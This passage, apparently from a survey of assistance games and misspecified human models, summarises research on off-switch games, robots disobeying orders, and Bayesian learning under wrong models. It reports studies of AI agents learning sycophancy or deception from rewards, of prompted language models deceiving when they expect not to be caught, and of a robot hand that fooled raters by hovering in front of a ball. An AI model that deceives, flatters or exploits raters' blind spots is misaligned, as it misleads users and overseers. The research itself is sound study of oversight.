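In these games the robot starts with beliefs about the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns them. The person first sends the robot some preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes they like better. The robot uses these to estimate how much the person would like a new recipe compared with their usual one, and then makes the new one, asks the person, or does nothing.

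If the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot defers only when it is uncertain what they want. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. The paper compares this robot to an ordinary neural network, which also outputs one number. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty deferred in some cases, even when they only approximated it.

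Asking also takes the person's time. If this reduces the payoff by 0.1 in the earlier example, the boundary for e falls from 0.18 to 0.12. If it reduces the payoff by more than 0.3, the robot should never ask, even if the person is a perfect judge.

Sometimes a person can't tell which of two options is better. Suppose they notice a difference in value only if it is more than 1.5. They would recognize that the action worth 2 is better than doing nothing, but they couldn't tell the action worth −1 from doing nothing. In such cases, Benavoli and colleagues give deferring a range of values rather than a single value, and subtract a penalty for the person's indecision. With a penalty of 0.5, deferring is worth between 0.95 and 1.25 in the example, and acting is worth 1.1. The robot acts if it judges deferring by the bottom of the range and defers if it judges by the top, and the human model doesn't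 determine which rule it should use.

Options can also be incomparable because a person cares about several things, such as taste and health, and has no fixed way to trade them off. The robot can then rule out a choice only if another is better in every respect, which often leaves it undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect such a robot to defer more often, because several sets of preferences are harder to learn than one, but they didn't test this.

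Large changes are hard to judge for another reason. A programmer may turn down a good rewrite of a whole program because it would take too long to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that can only make proposals, which the person accepts or rejects. One version of their formula is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ΔV − ρd²))).

ΔV is the improvement the proposal would bring by the person's own standards, d is how far it departs from the current version, and ρ is how hard it is for the person to judge large changes.

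Suppose a rewrite with d = 3 is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the programmer, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.6, and the programmer rejects it. An assistant that ignores how hard the rewrite is to judge concludes that it has only a 2% chance of being worth 4, and drops the idea. But this programmer would reject the rewrite 80% of the time even if it were worth 4, so the chance should fall only from 50% to 45%. The rewrite is still worth 0.67 on average, so the assistant should offer it in smaller pieces. If the rewrite is worth 4 and the assistant splits it into three equal steps, the penalty is 0.6 for each step instead of 5.4 for the whole rewrite, and the programmer has a 68% chance of accepting the first step.

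Zhu and colleagues prove that the proposals that reveal the most about ρ are ones the person will probably reject. For example, with β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and an improvement equal to the distance, the person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2. The most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, and the person accepts it 18% of the time.

In one simulation, the assistant had five proposals to lead a user to the right one of four goals. When large changes were hard for the user to judge, an assistant that planned two proposals ahead succeeded 51.5% of the time. One that also learned about the user's difficulty but planned only one proposal ahead succeeded 21.5% of the time. When large changes were easier to judge, planning ahead didn't help. In a second simulation, one assistant first made a less valuable proposal to see how the user would respond, and succeeded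 81.5% of the time. Another that looked equally far ahead but didn't allow for what it would learn from the response succeeded 55.5% of the time. All the users were simulated and followed the assumed formula exactly.

In the off-switch game, a person like this would make the robot less willing to ask about its biggest actions, because the person is most likely to block good actions when they are big. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by never letting the assistant act without approval.

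### Orders the robot may refuse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders and decides whether to follow each one. If its model of the person is correct and it maximizes expected reward, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives a wrong order. The more often the person errs, the more the robot can gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

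The effect of a wrong β depends on how the robot uses its evidence. A robot that adopts the preferences that best fit the orders takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, since a wrong β only rescales the inferred preferences. If the robot instead averages over its beliefs, its actions can change with β, as the biscuit example showed. The averaging robot performs best if its model is right, but Milli and colleagues suggest that developers may want to give up some performance for a method that tolerates errors.

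Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous. Suppose Nora can order a small mild curry, a medium one, or a large hot one. The robot assumes that she cares only about size and heat, and that her enjoyment rises or falls steadily with each. It scores the dishes −1, 0 and 1 on both. No weights on size and heat make the medium curry better than both of the others. Nora orders the medium one because the others contain nuts. The robot can't explain her order as a good choice, so it treats the order as a mistake and serves her one of the others.

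Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks features that matter to people obeys less often than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Seeing more orders may not correct this, for reasons the next section covers. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeys. A developer who is unsure which features matter to people should therefore include too many rather than too few.

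The paper also gives a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. A robot that acts on the preferences that best fit a person's orders should almost always follow the first order, because it has no earlier orders to weigh against it. If it would often refuse first orders, its model is probably missing features, and it should become more obedient.

### Teaching or merely acting

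People sometimes act differently because an assistant is learning from them, as in the paperclip example in the first section. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is teaching it. They call a person *literal* if they only pursue a goal, and *pedagogic* if they also choose informative actions. The robot can interpret either person's behaviour as literal or pedagogic.

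For example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and thinks it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface equally often, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, it becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is literal, and certain if it assumes the person is pedagogic.

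Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The proof applies to any game in which person and robot share the same reward:

1. A literal robot gives the best response to a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.
2. A person who teaches does so in a way that helps a literal robot, or at least does no harm. The literal robot therefore does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one.

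The block-building task from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose the person and the robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal person who wants B is equally likely to place their block in either position. A pedagogic person who wants B always places it on top, so a block at the side signals A. The table gives the chance of finishing the right shape.

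| Person | How the robot interprets the person | If 10% of people want A | If 30% of people want A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 90% | 70% |
| Literal | Literal | 90% | 70% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 55% | 65% |

The theorem holds in both columns, but it ranks the final results, and the losses from misjudging the person can rank differently. If 10% of people want A, taking a teacher literally lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, while taking a literal person for a teacher lowers it by 35. If 30% want A, the losses are 30 and 5 points. The pedagogic robot does better overall in the 30% case if more than one person in seven teaches, but in the 10% case more than three-quarters must teach.

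Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost people points, and the robot had to work out which colours were safe. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With the people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, but that difference was not statistically significant.

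The pedagogic robot used a leading model of how people teach, with settings fitted to these people. Milli and Dragan suggest that it failed because people differ in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. They also show that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want. Suppose people who want A turn left 60% of the time, and people who want B turn left 40% of the time. A model that predicts 90% and 10% is inaccurate, but it infers the correct goal 60% of the time. A model that predicts 49% and 50% is much more accurate, but it infers B from a left turn and A from a right turn, so it is correct only 40% of the time.

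Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot by arguing that it gives people more control. As explained in the first section, a literal robot never builds A if only 10% of people want it, but a pedagogic robot will if the person places a block at the side. They prove that the robot needs only one round of reasoning about how a person would teach a literal robot. The resulting strategy is the best possible if, after that round, each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person.

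This guarantee assumes that the person teaches and is almost perfectly rational. In the 10% case, if each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and the person expects a literal robot that chooses with β = 1, someone who wants B gains only 0.2 by placing their block on top. If the person's own β is 2, they would do so only 60% of the time, so a block at the side would be weak evidence for A. The robot would build A after one such block only if it assumed the person's β was at least about 10. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their method by calculation and did not test it with people, who might not discover the signals.

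If the assistant and the person interact many times, they could instead learn to understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning methods with which the assistant and person eventually earn an average reward at least 63% as high as the best pair of fixed strategies would. This guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too.

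### Building houses with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested much larger assistance games in Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both of them earn one point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

The researchers trained assistants with eight human models. Two of the models had learned to build by maximizing reward. One of these was close to optimal, and the other approximated Boltzmann rationality. The other six models imitated recordings of five people, and three of those six also planned ahead. The researchers tested every assistant with all eight models, playing 100 games for each pair. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing models did worst.

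Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The two partners were unlike real people. After three minutes of building alone, they had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. They also predicted real people's moves poorly, with errors of 12.2 for the Boltzmann-type partner and 6.9 for the near-optimal one, compared with about 2 for the other models. An assistant trained with such a fast and accurate partner probably learns to infer too much from each block and gets little practice helping someone slow. But a Boltzmann partner with a much lower β might have trained a better assistant, so the result doesn't rule out the Boltzmann formula.

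The researchers chose an assistant trained with a model that combined imitation and planning, and compared it with one that had learned to imitate a human helper. They tested both first with the simulated partner, then with 16 real people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper.

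| Helper | Simulated person's building actions | Share of the house the helper built | Real people's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Assistant that imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| Assistant trained in the game | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with the game-trained assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself. It had learned, without being programmed to, to treat a removed block as evidence about the plan, much as the robot in the off-switch game treats the person's decision as evidence about the action.

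The study shows that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people. The 16 participants never worked with an assistant trained with a rational or Boltzmann-type partner, so the study doesn't measure how much the choice of human model mattered to them.

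## Why more data may not correct a wrong model

An assistant that helps someone for months sees far more of their behaviour than most of these experiments recorded. The extra data will usually reveal more of what the person wants if the assistant's human model is correct, but if the model is misspecified, the assistant grows more confident in the best-fitting of several wrong explanations. *Which Misspecifications Persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) points out that a purely Bayesian agent can never come to believe an explanation to which it initially assigned zero probability.

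### What the agent ends up believing

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the beliefs of a Bayesian agent with an incorrect model end up within a particular set of explanations. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a very general class of models that these are the explanations with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Maximum likelihood picks out the same explanations with unlimited data.

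Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason. Suppose an agent considers two explanations, with divergences K₁ and K₂ from the truth. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, and the logarithm of this ratio averages K₂ − K₁. After n observations,

odds of explanation 1 against explanation 2 ≈ initial odds × exp(n(K₂ − K₁)).

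Unless the divergences are equal, the probability of the worse-fitting explanation shrinks exponentially.

The explanation that fits best may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose Nora slightly prefers cooking and cooks on 60% of nights. Her assistant considers only two explanations. The first is that she loves cooking and would cook on 95% of nights, and the second is that she slightly prefers takeaway and would cook on 45%. The first has a divergence of 0.56 and the second 0.05. After 20 nights, 12 of them spent cooking, the assistant puts the odds that she prefers takeaway at about 27,000 to one. The first explanation fits her behaviour worse, but it would have led the assistant to choose cooking, which she prefers.

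Berk also gave an example in which beliefs never settle. A fair coin shows how this can happen. An agent watches the tosses but considers only two possibilities, that heads comes up 1/4 of the time or 3/4 of the time. Both fit equally badly. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so if the agent starts undecided, the odds are 3 to the power of (heads − tails). This difference is a random walk that tends to wander further from zero as the tosses continue but always returns to it. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 96% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one possibility. Later it will be just as sure of the other, and it will keep switching forever.

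### When actions affect what the agent sees

The agent in these examples only watches. An assistant also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash equilibrium* describes where this can lead. They define it for games with any number of players, but one agent is enough to show the idea. The fit of an explanation θ now depends on how often the agent takes each action:

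K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) × KL(a, θ), with the sum running over all actions a.

Here σ(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and KL(a, θ) is the divergence of θ's predictions from the true results of that action. The agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it has a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes is a best action given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to explanations with the lowest K(σ, θ).

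An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so no data can contradict what the agent believes about it.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one such equilibrium. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at one. (This proof adds small random variations to the payoffs and assumes that players care only about the immediate payoff, but they extend it to some players who plan ahead.)

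One of their examples is an instructor with a wrong model of students. The instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Neither has any effect, and each performance is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the instructor criticizes everything below average, the performance after criticism is better by 0.80 on average, because the first was unusually bad. After praise, the next is worse by 0.80 on average. An instructor who doesn't account for this concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes some above-average performances too.

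In another example, a seller can't settle on one price. The seller charges either 2, which sells 34 units on average, or 10, which sells 2, and underestimates how sharply sales fall as the price rises. While the price is 2, revenue is 68, but the best-fitting explanation predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. At 10, revenue is only 20, and every well-fitting explanation now predicts more revenue at 2. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36. The error costs only about 2% of revenue, because charging 10 produces data that lead the seller back to 2.

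A wrong model can still lead to the right action. Suppose the tax on an income of z is 0.05z² and an effort of x costs a worker 0.05x². Income equals effort plus luck. The best effort is 5, but the worker wrongly thinks every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. If the worker estimates this rate by dividing tax by income, the result is the average rate, which is lower than the rate on the next pound, and the worker chooses an effort of 6.7. If the worker instead fits a straight line to the tax on slightly different incomes, the slope gives the correct rate for the next pound, and the worker chooses 5. The worker is still wrong about the tax on much higher or lower incomes, but the choice of effort doesn't depend on that.

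### An assistant that stops offering cake

The assistant in the biscuit example can get stuck in a much worse equilibrium. The person values a biscuit at 1 and cake at θ = 3, with β = 2 and a discount rate of 0.5. The assistant uses the correct β but assumes a discount rate of 0.9, and it assigns equal probability to θ = 0.5 and θ = 3.

| Choice | What the person does | Prediction if θ = 0.5 | Prediction if θ = 3 |
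|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuit now or cake in three steps | Takes the biscuit 78% of the time | 78% | 9% |
| Biscuit now or cake now | Takes the cake 98% of the time | 27% | 98% |

1. The assistant watches ten choices of the first kind, and the person takes the biscuit eight times. The odds are now almost three million to one that θ is 0.5.

2. The assistant then starts serving a snack each day. It thinks a biscuit is worth 1 and cake 0.5, so it serves biscuits. It could let the person choose between the two, but it expects them to pick the cake by mistake 27% of the time, which would make the choice worth only 0.87.

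3. The person eats the biscuits. Both values of θ predict this, so the assistant's belief stays the same. Every day the person gets a snack worth 1 when they could have had one worth 3.

This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Serving biscuits is best given the assistant's belief, and the belief fits the data perfectly. If the assistant offered the second kind of choice, it would start serving cake after seeing the person take the cake only eleven times in a row. But by its own estimate, each offer would lose 0.13 and have almost no chance of revealing anything useful.

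Watching more choices of the first kind would not help, because the wrong explanation predicts them almost perfectly. Even with an equal mix of the two kinds, θ = 0.5 would fit better. The assistant would reach the right conclusion only if at least 54% of the choices were of the second kind.

### When a small error destroys learning

People also learn from each other's choices, and two well-known results about this kind of learning seem to conflict. As *Learning about informativeness* (2024) recounts, Frick, Iijima and Ishii found in 2020 that even a slight misunderstanding of other people's preferences can cause a severe breakdown in learning. Bohren and Hauser, however, found in 2021 that learning survives minor errors.

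A calculation in *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) helps explain the difference. Suppose diners decide one after another whether to go to a restaurant, and each can see what the earlier ones did. A fraction q of them ignore the others and rely on their own information. The rest rely on what the crowd's choices suggest. Everyone overestimates by ξ how much the average diner likes this kind of food. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

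1. Say the restaurant's true quality is θ₀ but the crowd has come to believe it is θ̂. The independent diners respond to θ₀ and the others to θ̂, so the average appeal behind their choices is qθ₀ + (1 − q)θ̂, plus the average taste for the food.

2. A diner who believes θ̂ expects an average appeal of θ̂ plus the average taste plus ξ.

3. The belief is stable only if the two are equal, which requires θ₀ − θ̂ = ξ / q.

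When ξ is 0.01, the crowd misjudges the quality by 0.02 if half the diners choose independently, and by 1 if only 1% do. The copied choices add no new information about the restaurant, but diners misinterpret all of them.

Learning is therefore robust when enough new information keeps arriving to outweigh the error. In Bohren and Hauser's model, it keeps arriving because some people always act on their own information. In Frick, Iijima and Ishii's model, people receive private information only at the start and then watch each other, so the new information runs out and even a tiny error eventually dominates.

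A modeling error is also less likely to change the final belief if the possible answers are far apart. If the restaurant's quality can only be 0 or 1 and a tenth of diners are independent, the correct belief remains the best fit as long as ξ is below about 0.05. If the quality could take any value, the same error would always shift the belief a little.

An assistant that learns from people who mostly accept its suggestions could have the same problem, because it learns little about what they want except from the choices they make for themselves.

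A small error can also be useful. *Learning about informativeness* cites work by Arieli and colleagues showing that people who slightly underrate the quality of others' information can do better as a group, because the expected number who choose wrongly is finite.

### When a wrong model outlives a better one

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) emphasizes that agents in a Berk-Nash equilibrium never suspect that their own model is wrong. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) studies an agent who also considers a rival model. The agent acts on one model at a time and tracks the Bayes factor, the probability of all the data so far under the rival model divided by its probability under the current one. The agent switches models when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α. Statisticians often treat a factor of 20 as strong evidence.

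Ba illustrates this with an artist who chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of a(a + 0.5). Average sales are (a + talent) × demand. The artist's true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1, which earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The artist is wrong about their talent and tries to work out demand from sales.

| Talent the artist believes in | Effort | Average sales | Demand the artist infers | Effort that then looks best |
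|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

An overconfident artist blames disappointing sales on low demand and stops trying. At zero effort, sales are 2, exactly what one would expect with a talent of 2 and a demand of 1, so the data no longer favour the correct model. The artist keeps earning 2 instead of 2.5. An underconfident artist alternates between efforts of 1 and 2, and no single level of demand explains the sales at both. Evidence for the correct model therefore builds up until the artist abandons the wrong one, however high the threshold for switching is.

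The overconfident artist is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the model exactly predicts the results of the actions the agent takes. A model survives a rival if there is some chance that the agent eventually stops switching and keeps the model forever. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive every rival, including the correct model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent has some chance of never leaving. If there is no such equilibrium, a rival with almost the same predictions can displace the model if they are slightly closer to the truth.

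Whether the wrong model persists also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. It is safe from every rival only if, under the model, the agent initially assigns the explanations behind the equilibrium a probability of more than 1/α, which is 5% if α is 20. Suppose the artist starts at zero effort and assigns a 10% probability to a demand of 1. That explanation predicts sales at zero effort as well as the truth does, so the data are at least a tenth as probable under the wrong model as under the correct one. The Bayes factor therefore can't exceed 10, which is less than α, so the artist never switches.

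The biscuit-serving assistant would not switch either, even if it also considered a rival model with the correct discount rate of 0.5 and the same initial beliefs about θ. After the ten choices, the Bayes factor is only about 1.8, and serving biscuits does not change it.

Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives a similar example about investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and so never find out that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the truth. An assistant that is too pessimistic about an option is likewise harder to correct than one that is too optimistic, because only the optimistic one tries it.

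Lowering the threshold makes the agent more likely to abandon a wrong model, but also more likely to abandon a correct one because of unlucky data. If the number of alternative models is unlimited, some may happen to fit the data so well that the agent abandons even the true model.

### AI systems with a wrong model of their raters

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply Berk-Nash equilibrium to AI agents. Their first theorem is about an agent that can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Raters reward agreement with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The agent wrongly assumes that these add up to 1, so it believes that if raters like agreement, they must dislike honesty. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting estimate of the chance that agreement earns a reward is

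θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H).

It agrees if θ is above one half. The table applies the theorem to four cases.

| Chance of reward for honesty | Chance of reward for agreement | Behaviour with the wrong model | Behaviour with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Either, depending on past behaviour | Honest |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Can switch back and forth | Honest |
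| 0.4 | 0.7 | Agrees | Agrees |

In the second row, an agent that always agrees earns a reward 60% of the time and concludes that honesty would earn one only 40% of the time, so it never tries honesty. An agent that is always honest likewise never tries agreeing. In the third row, both behaviours usually go unrewarded, so whichever one the agent uses, the other looks better. With this wrong model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour when raters reward it more than half the time and reward agreement less than half the time. With a correct model, raters would only need to reward honesty more often than agreement.

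The second theorem is about an agent choosing between honesty and deception. Honesty has a fixed payoff, while deception has a higher payoff if it succeeds and a lower one if the agent is caught. The true risk of being caught is high enough to make honesty the better choice, but the agent can consider only a limited range of risks. If every risk in that range is low enough to favor deception, the agent always deceives, however often it is caught. If every risk in the range is high enough to favor honesty, it is always honest. If the range includes both kinds of risk, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not, because an agent that keeps deceiving learns how risky it is. But an honest agent gets no such evidence, so it could still become optimistic enough to try deception.

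These theorems show what follows if an agent has these particular wrong beliefs, but the experiments only partly address whether language models have them. Xu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models learned only from a record in the prompt of their last ten actions and rewards.

In the first experiment, each model chose between agreeing and being honest 50 times in a row, under 100 combinations of reward probabilities. The results resembled the theorem's predictions. The models were mostly honest when only honesty was usually rewarded, varied widely from run to run when both answers were usually rewarded, and switched most often when neither was. But an agent that repeated rewarded answers and switched after unrewarded ones would produce much the same pattern, without assuming that the two probabilities add up to 1.

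In the second experiment, the payoff was 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and -100 for getting caught, so deception had the higher expected payoff only if the risk of getting caught was below 45%. The researchers used system prompts to make the models overconfident, pessimistic or undecided about the risk. The overconfident models deceived almost every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught, and the pessimistic models almost never did, even when there was no risk. The undecided models deceived less as the risk rose, but often still deceived to some extent when it was above 45%.

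Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design an AI system's beliefs so that unsafe actions never look worthwhile to it. The experiment shows that a prompt can produce this behaviour and that a few dozen contrary outcomes don't undo it. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such rigid beliefs, or that developers could reliably train them into a model.

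## Finding the parts of a human model that a decision depends on

A human model contains many assumptions, and a developer rarely has the time or data to check them all. Recent theory describes when a simple human model can replace a more complicated one. A developer who is uncertain about a few numbers, such as β and γ, can also calculate how much each one affects a particular decision.

### Different people who need the same help

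Someone with an injured shoulder may have to do dull exercises for weeks before it heals. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies an app that encourages such a person. In the model, the person moves along a chain of states that ends in recovery. Exercising is unpleasant but tends to move them forward, while skipping a session risks losing progress or giving up. The app can make exercise less unpleasant, such as with a badge, or briefly raise the person's discount rate γ, such as by asking them to imagine the future vividly. Each intervention carries a penalty in the model.

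Nofshin and colleagues call two human models *AI-equivalent* if the assistant's best policy is the same under both. The models can differ in what the person wants, and even in what the person will do.

For example, suppose each session brings the person one step closer to recovery, which is worth 10, and giving up is worth 0. If each session costs the person c and there are k sessions to go, carrying on to the end is worth

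10γᵏ − c(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹).

The app can send a message that raises γ by 0.2 for one session. Ana has a γ of 0.5 and a c of 2. Ben is more patient but hates exercise more, with a γ of 0.7 and a c of 4. The table shows how much carrying on is worth to each of them.

| Sessions to go | Ana, no message | Ana, message | Ben, no message | Ben, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
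| 2 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −1.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −0.95 | −5.33 | −3.55 |

Ana and Ben both exercise without help when they have one session to go, need a message when they have two, and ignore the message when they have three. If messages have little downside, the app should send one only when they have two sessions to go. An app that mistook Ben for Ana would be wrong about his patience and his dislike of exercise, but it would still help him as well as possible.

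This depends on what the app can do. Suppose it could instead lower c by 1, and this was cheaper than sending the message. With two sessions to go, that would be enough for Ana, who would value carrying on at 1.00, but not for Ben, who would value it at −0.20. The same mistake would now make Ben give up.

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy for their chain model always has the same form. The app does nothing when the person is too far from the goal, helps in the middle, and does nothing again once the person will carry on alone. (Any of these stretches can be empty.) They also prove the converse, that if the best policy for a more complicated person has this form, some version of the chain model is AI-equivalent to that person. This covers:

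- people who become more motivated as they get closer to the goal,
- people whose progress has several dimensions, such as strength and everyday tasks, as long as one distance from the goal can summarize them,
- people who may suddenly give up for any of several reasons, such as a new injury,
- people on whom the app's interventions have the opposite of the intended effect.

In the last case, the chain model that replaces the true model assumes that interventions have no effect. It wrongly predicts how the person would respond to an intervention, but under both models the app should never intervene.

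The researchers also simulated people who fell outside these groups. The app had to learn about each person while helping them. The table compares the app's reward in the sixth attempt with the reward of the best of five other methods. Those five included learning without a human model and always using the same intervention. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| How the person departs from the chain model | Small departure: chain model | Small departure: best other method | Large departure: chain model | Large departure: best other method |
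|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of recovery varies randomly | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| The discount rate varies randomly | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| The person makes Boltzmann mistakes | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| The unpleasantness of exercise varies randomly | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| The app mismeasures the distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

When the unpleasantness of exercise varied, even an app that knew the person's true model did badly, so the problem is hard for any method. Mismeasuring progress is a failure of the chain model itself. Misjudging how close the person was to giving up did less harm, so a developer with limited data should measure progress first.

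All the people in these tests were simulated, and the averages leave out anyone whom even an app with full information couldn't have helped. The app was also given recovery as the goal from the start. An assistant that has to learn what the person wants would also need its human model to do that.

### Raters who misjudge what an AI did

In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. A reward model that connects this feedback to what the hand really did will learn to reward hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose connecting the feedback to what the raters believed the hand did.

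They describe behaviour by its features, such as grasping or hovering. Let Rᵢ be the reward for feature i, λᵢ how much of it the behaviour has, and εᵢ how much of it the rater thinks the behaviour has. Then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and rating = Σ εᵢRᵢ.

A *belief model* specifies the features, the values of λ and ε, and any limits on the possible rewards. For the robot hand, it works like this:

1. In a video from the front, the hand hovers, but the rater believes that it grasps the ball and gives a rating of 1. Grasping is therefore worth 1.
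2. This rating says nothing about the value of hovering, which could still be 5 or −5.
3. In a video from the side, the rater sees the gap between hand and ball and gives a rating of 0. Hovering is therefore worth 0.

A belief model is *complete* if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the value of any possible behaviour. Lang and Forré prove that this holds if the features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believes they see in some observation. Raters can therefore be wrong about many things, as long as they recognize every important feature some of the time. In one example, a rater misses a security flaw in a piece of code, so the feedback is compatible with a reward function that favours security flaws. Adding code in which the rater notices a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one.

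Nobody has a complete list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré also study rough belief models. A rough model *covers* the true one if, for every reward the true model allows, the rough model has a reward that gives the same value to every behaviour and the same rating to every observation. They prove that if a rough model is complete and covers the true one, any reward that fits the ratings under the rough model gives the correct values.

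A very flexible model is more likely to cover the true one, but it may also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater looks from below, can't tell the upper row from the lower one, and doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or reflected. A model that treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button as different still covers the rater's model. It is complete if it has to give equal rewards to rotated and reflected arrangements. Without this requirement, it could give a reward of 1 for pressing the empty square beside the button in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image. The rater can't tell the two apart and considers them equally likely, so these rewards cancel out in every rating, as the extra rewards for hot and cold deliveries did in an earlier section.

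Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model by using the internal activations of a large AI model as features. Developers would run one version of the model on everything the AI did and another on what the rater saw. They would fit rewards to the ratings using the second version's activations, then apply those rewards to the first version's. The second version must share the rater's blind spots. If the rater only lacked information, hiding the same information from the model might be enough. Otherwise, developers could prompt the model to think like a rater or use a less capable version from earlier in its training.

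Lang and Forré did not test this proposal. A prompt might change what the AI model writes without giving its activations the rater's blind spots. Their theorem also requires exact covering, so it gives no guarantee for a model that is slightly wrong. If the proposal worked, it would offer more than AI equivalence does, because a complete covering model gives the right value for every behaviour in the environment and so remains useful when the assistant's options change. Ana's model stopped working for Ben as soon as the app had a new option.

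### Finding where the action changes

Often a developer has a human model but is unsure about some of its numbers. A simple procedure can show which ones to investigate:

1. Find the assistant's best action using the best guess for every number.
2. Vary one number across its plausible range and note where the best action changes.
3. If it changes, calculate how much the assistant would gain on average by learning the number before it acts.

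*Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty* gives a more careful version of step 2. The method averages over the other uncertain numbers instead of fixing them, and searches for values at which two options tie for best.

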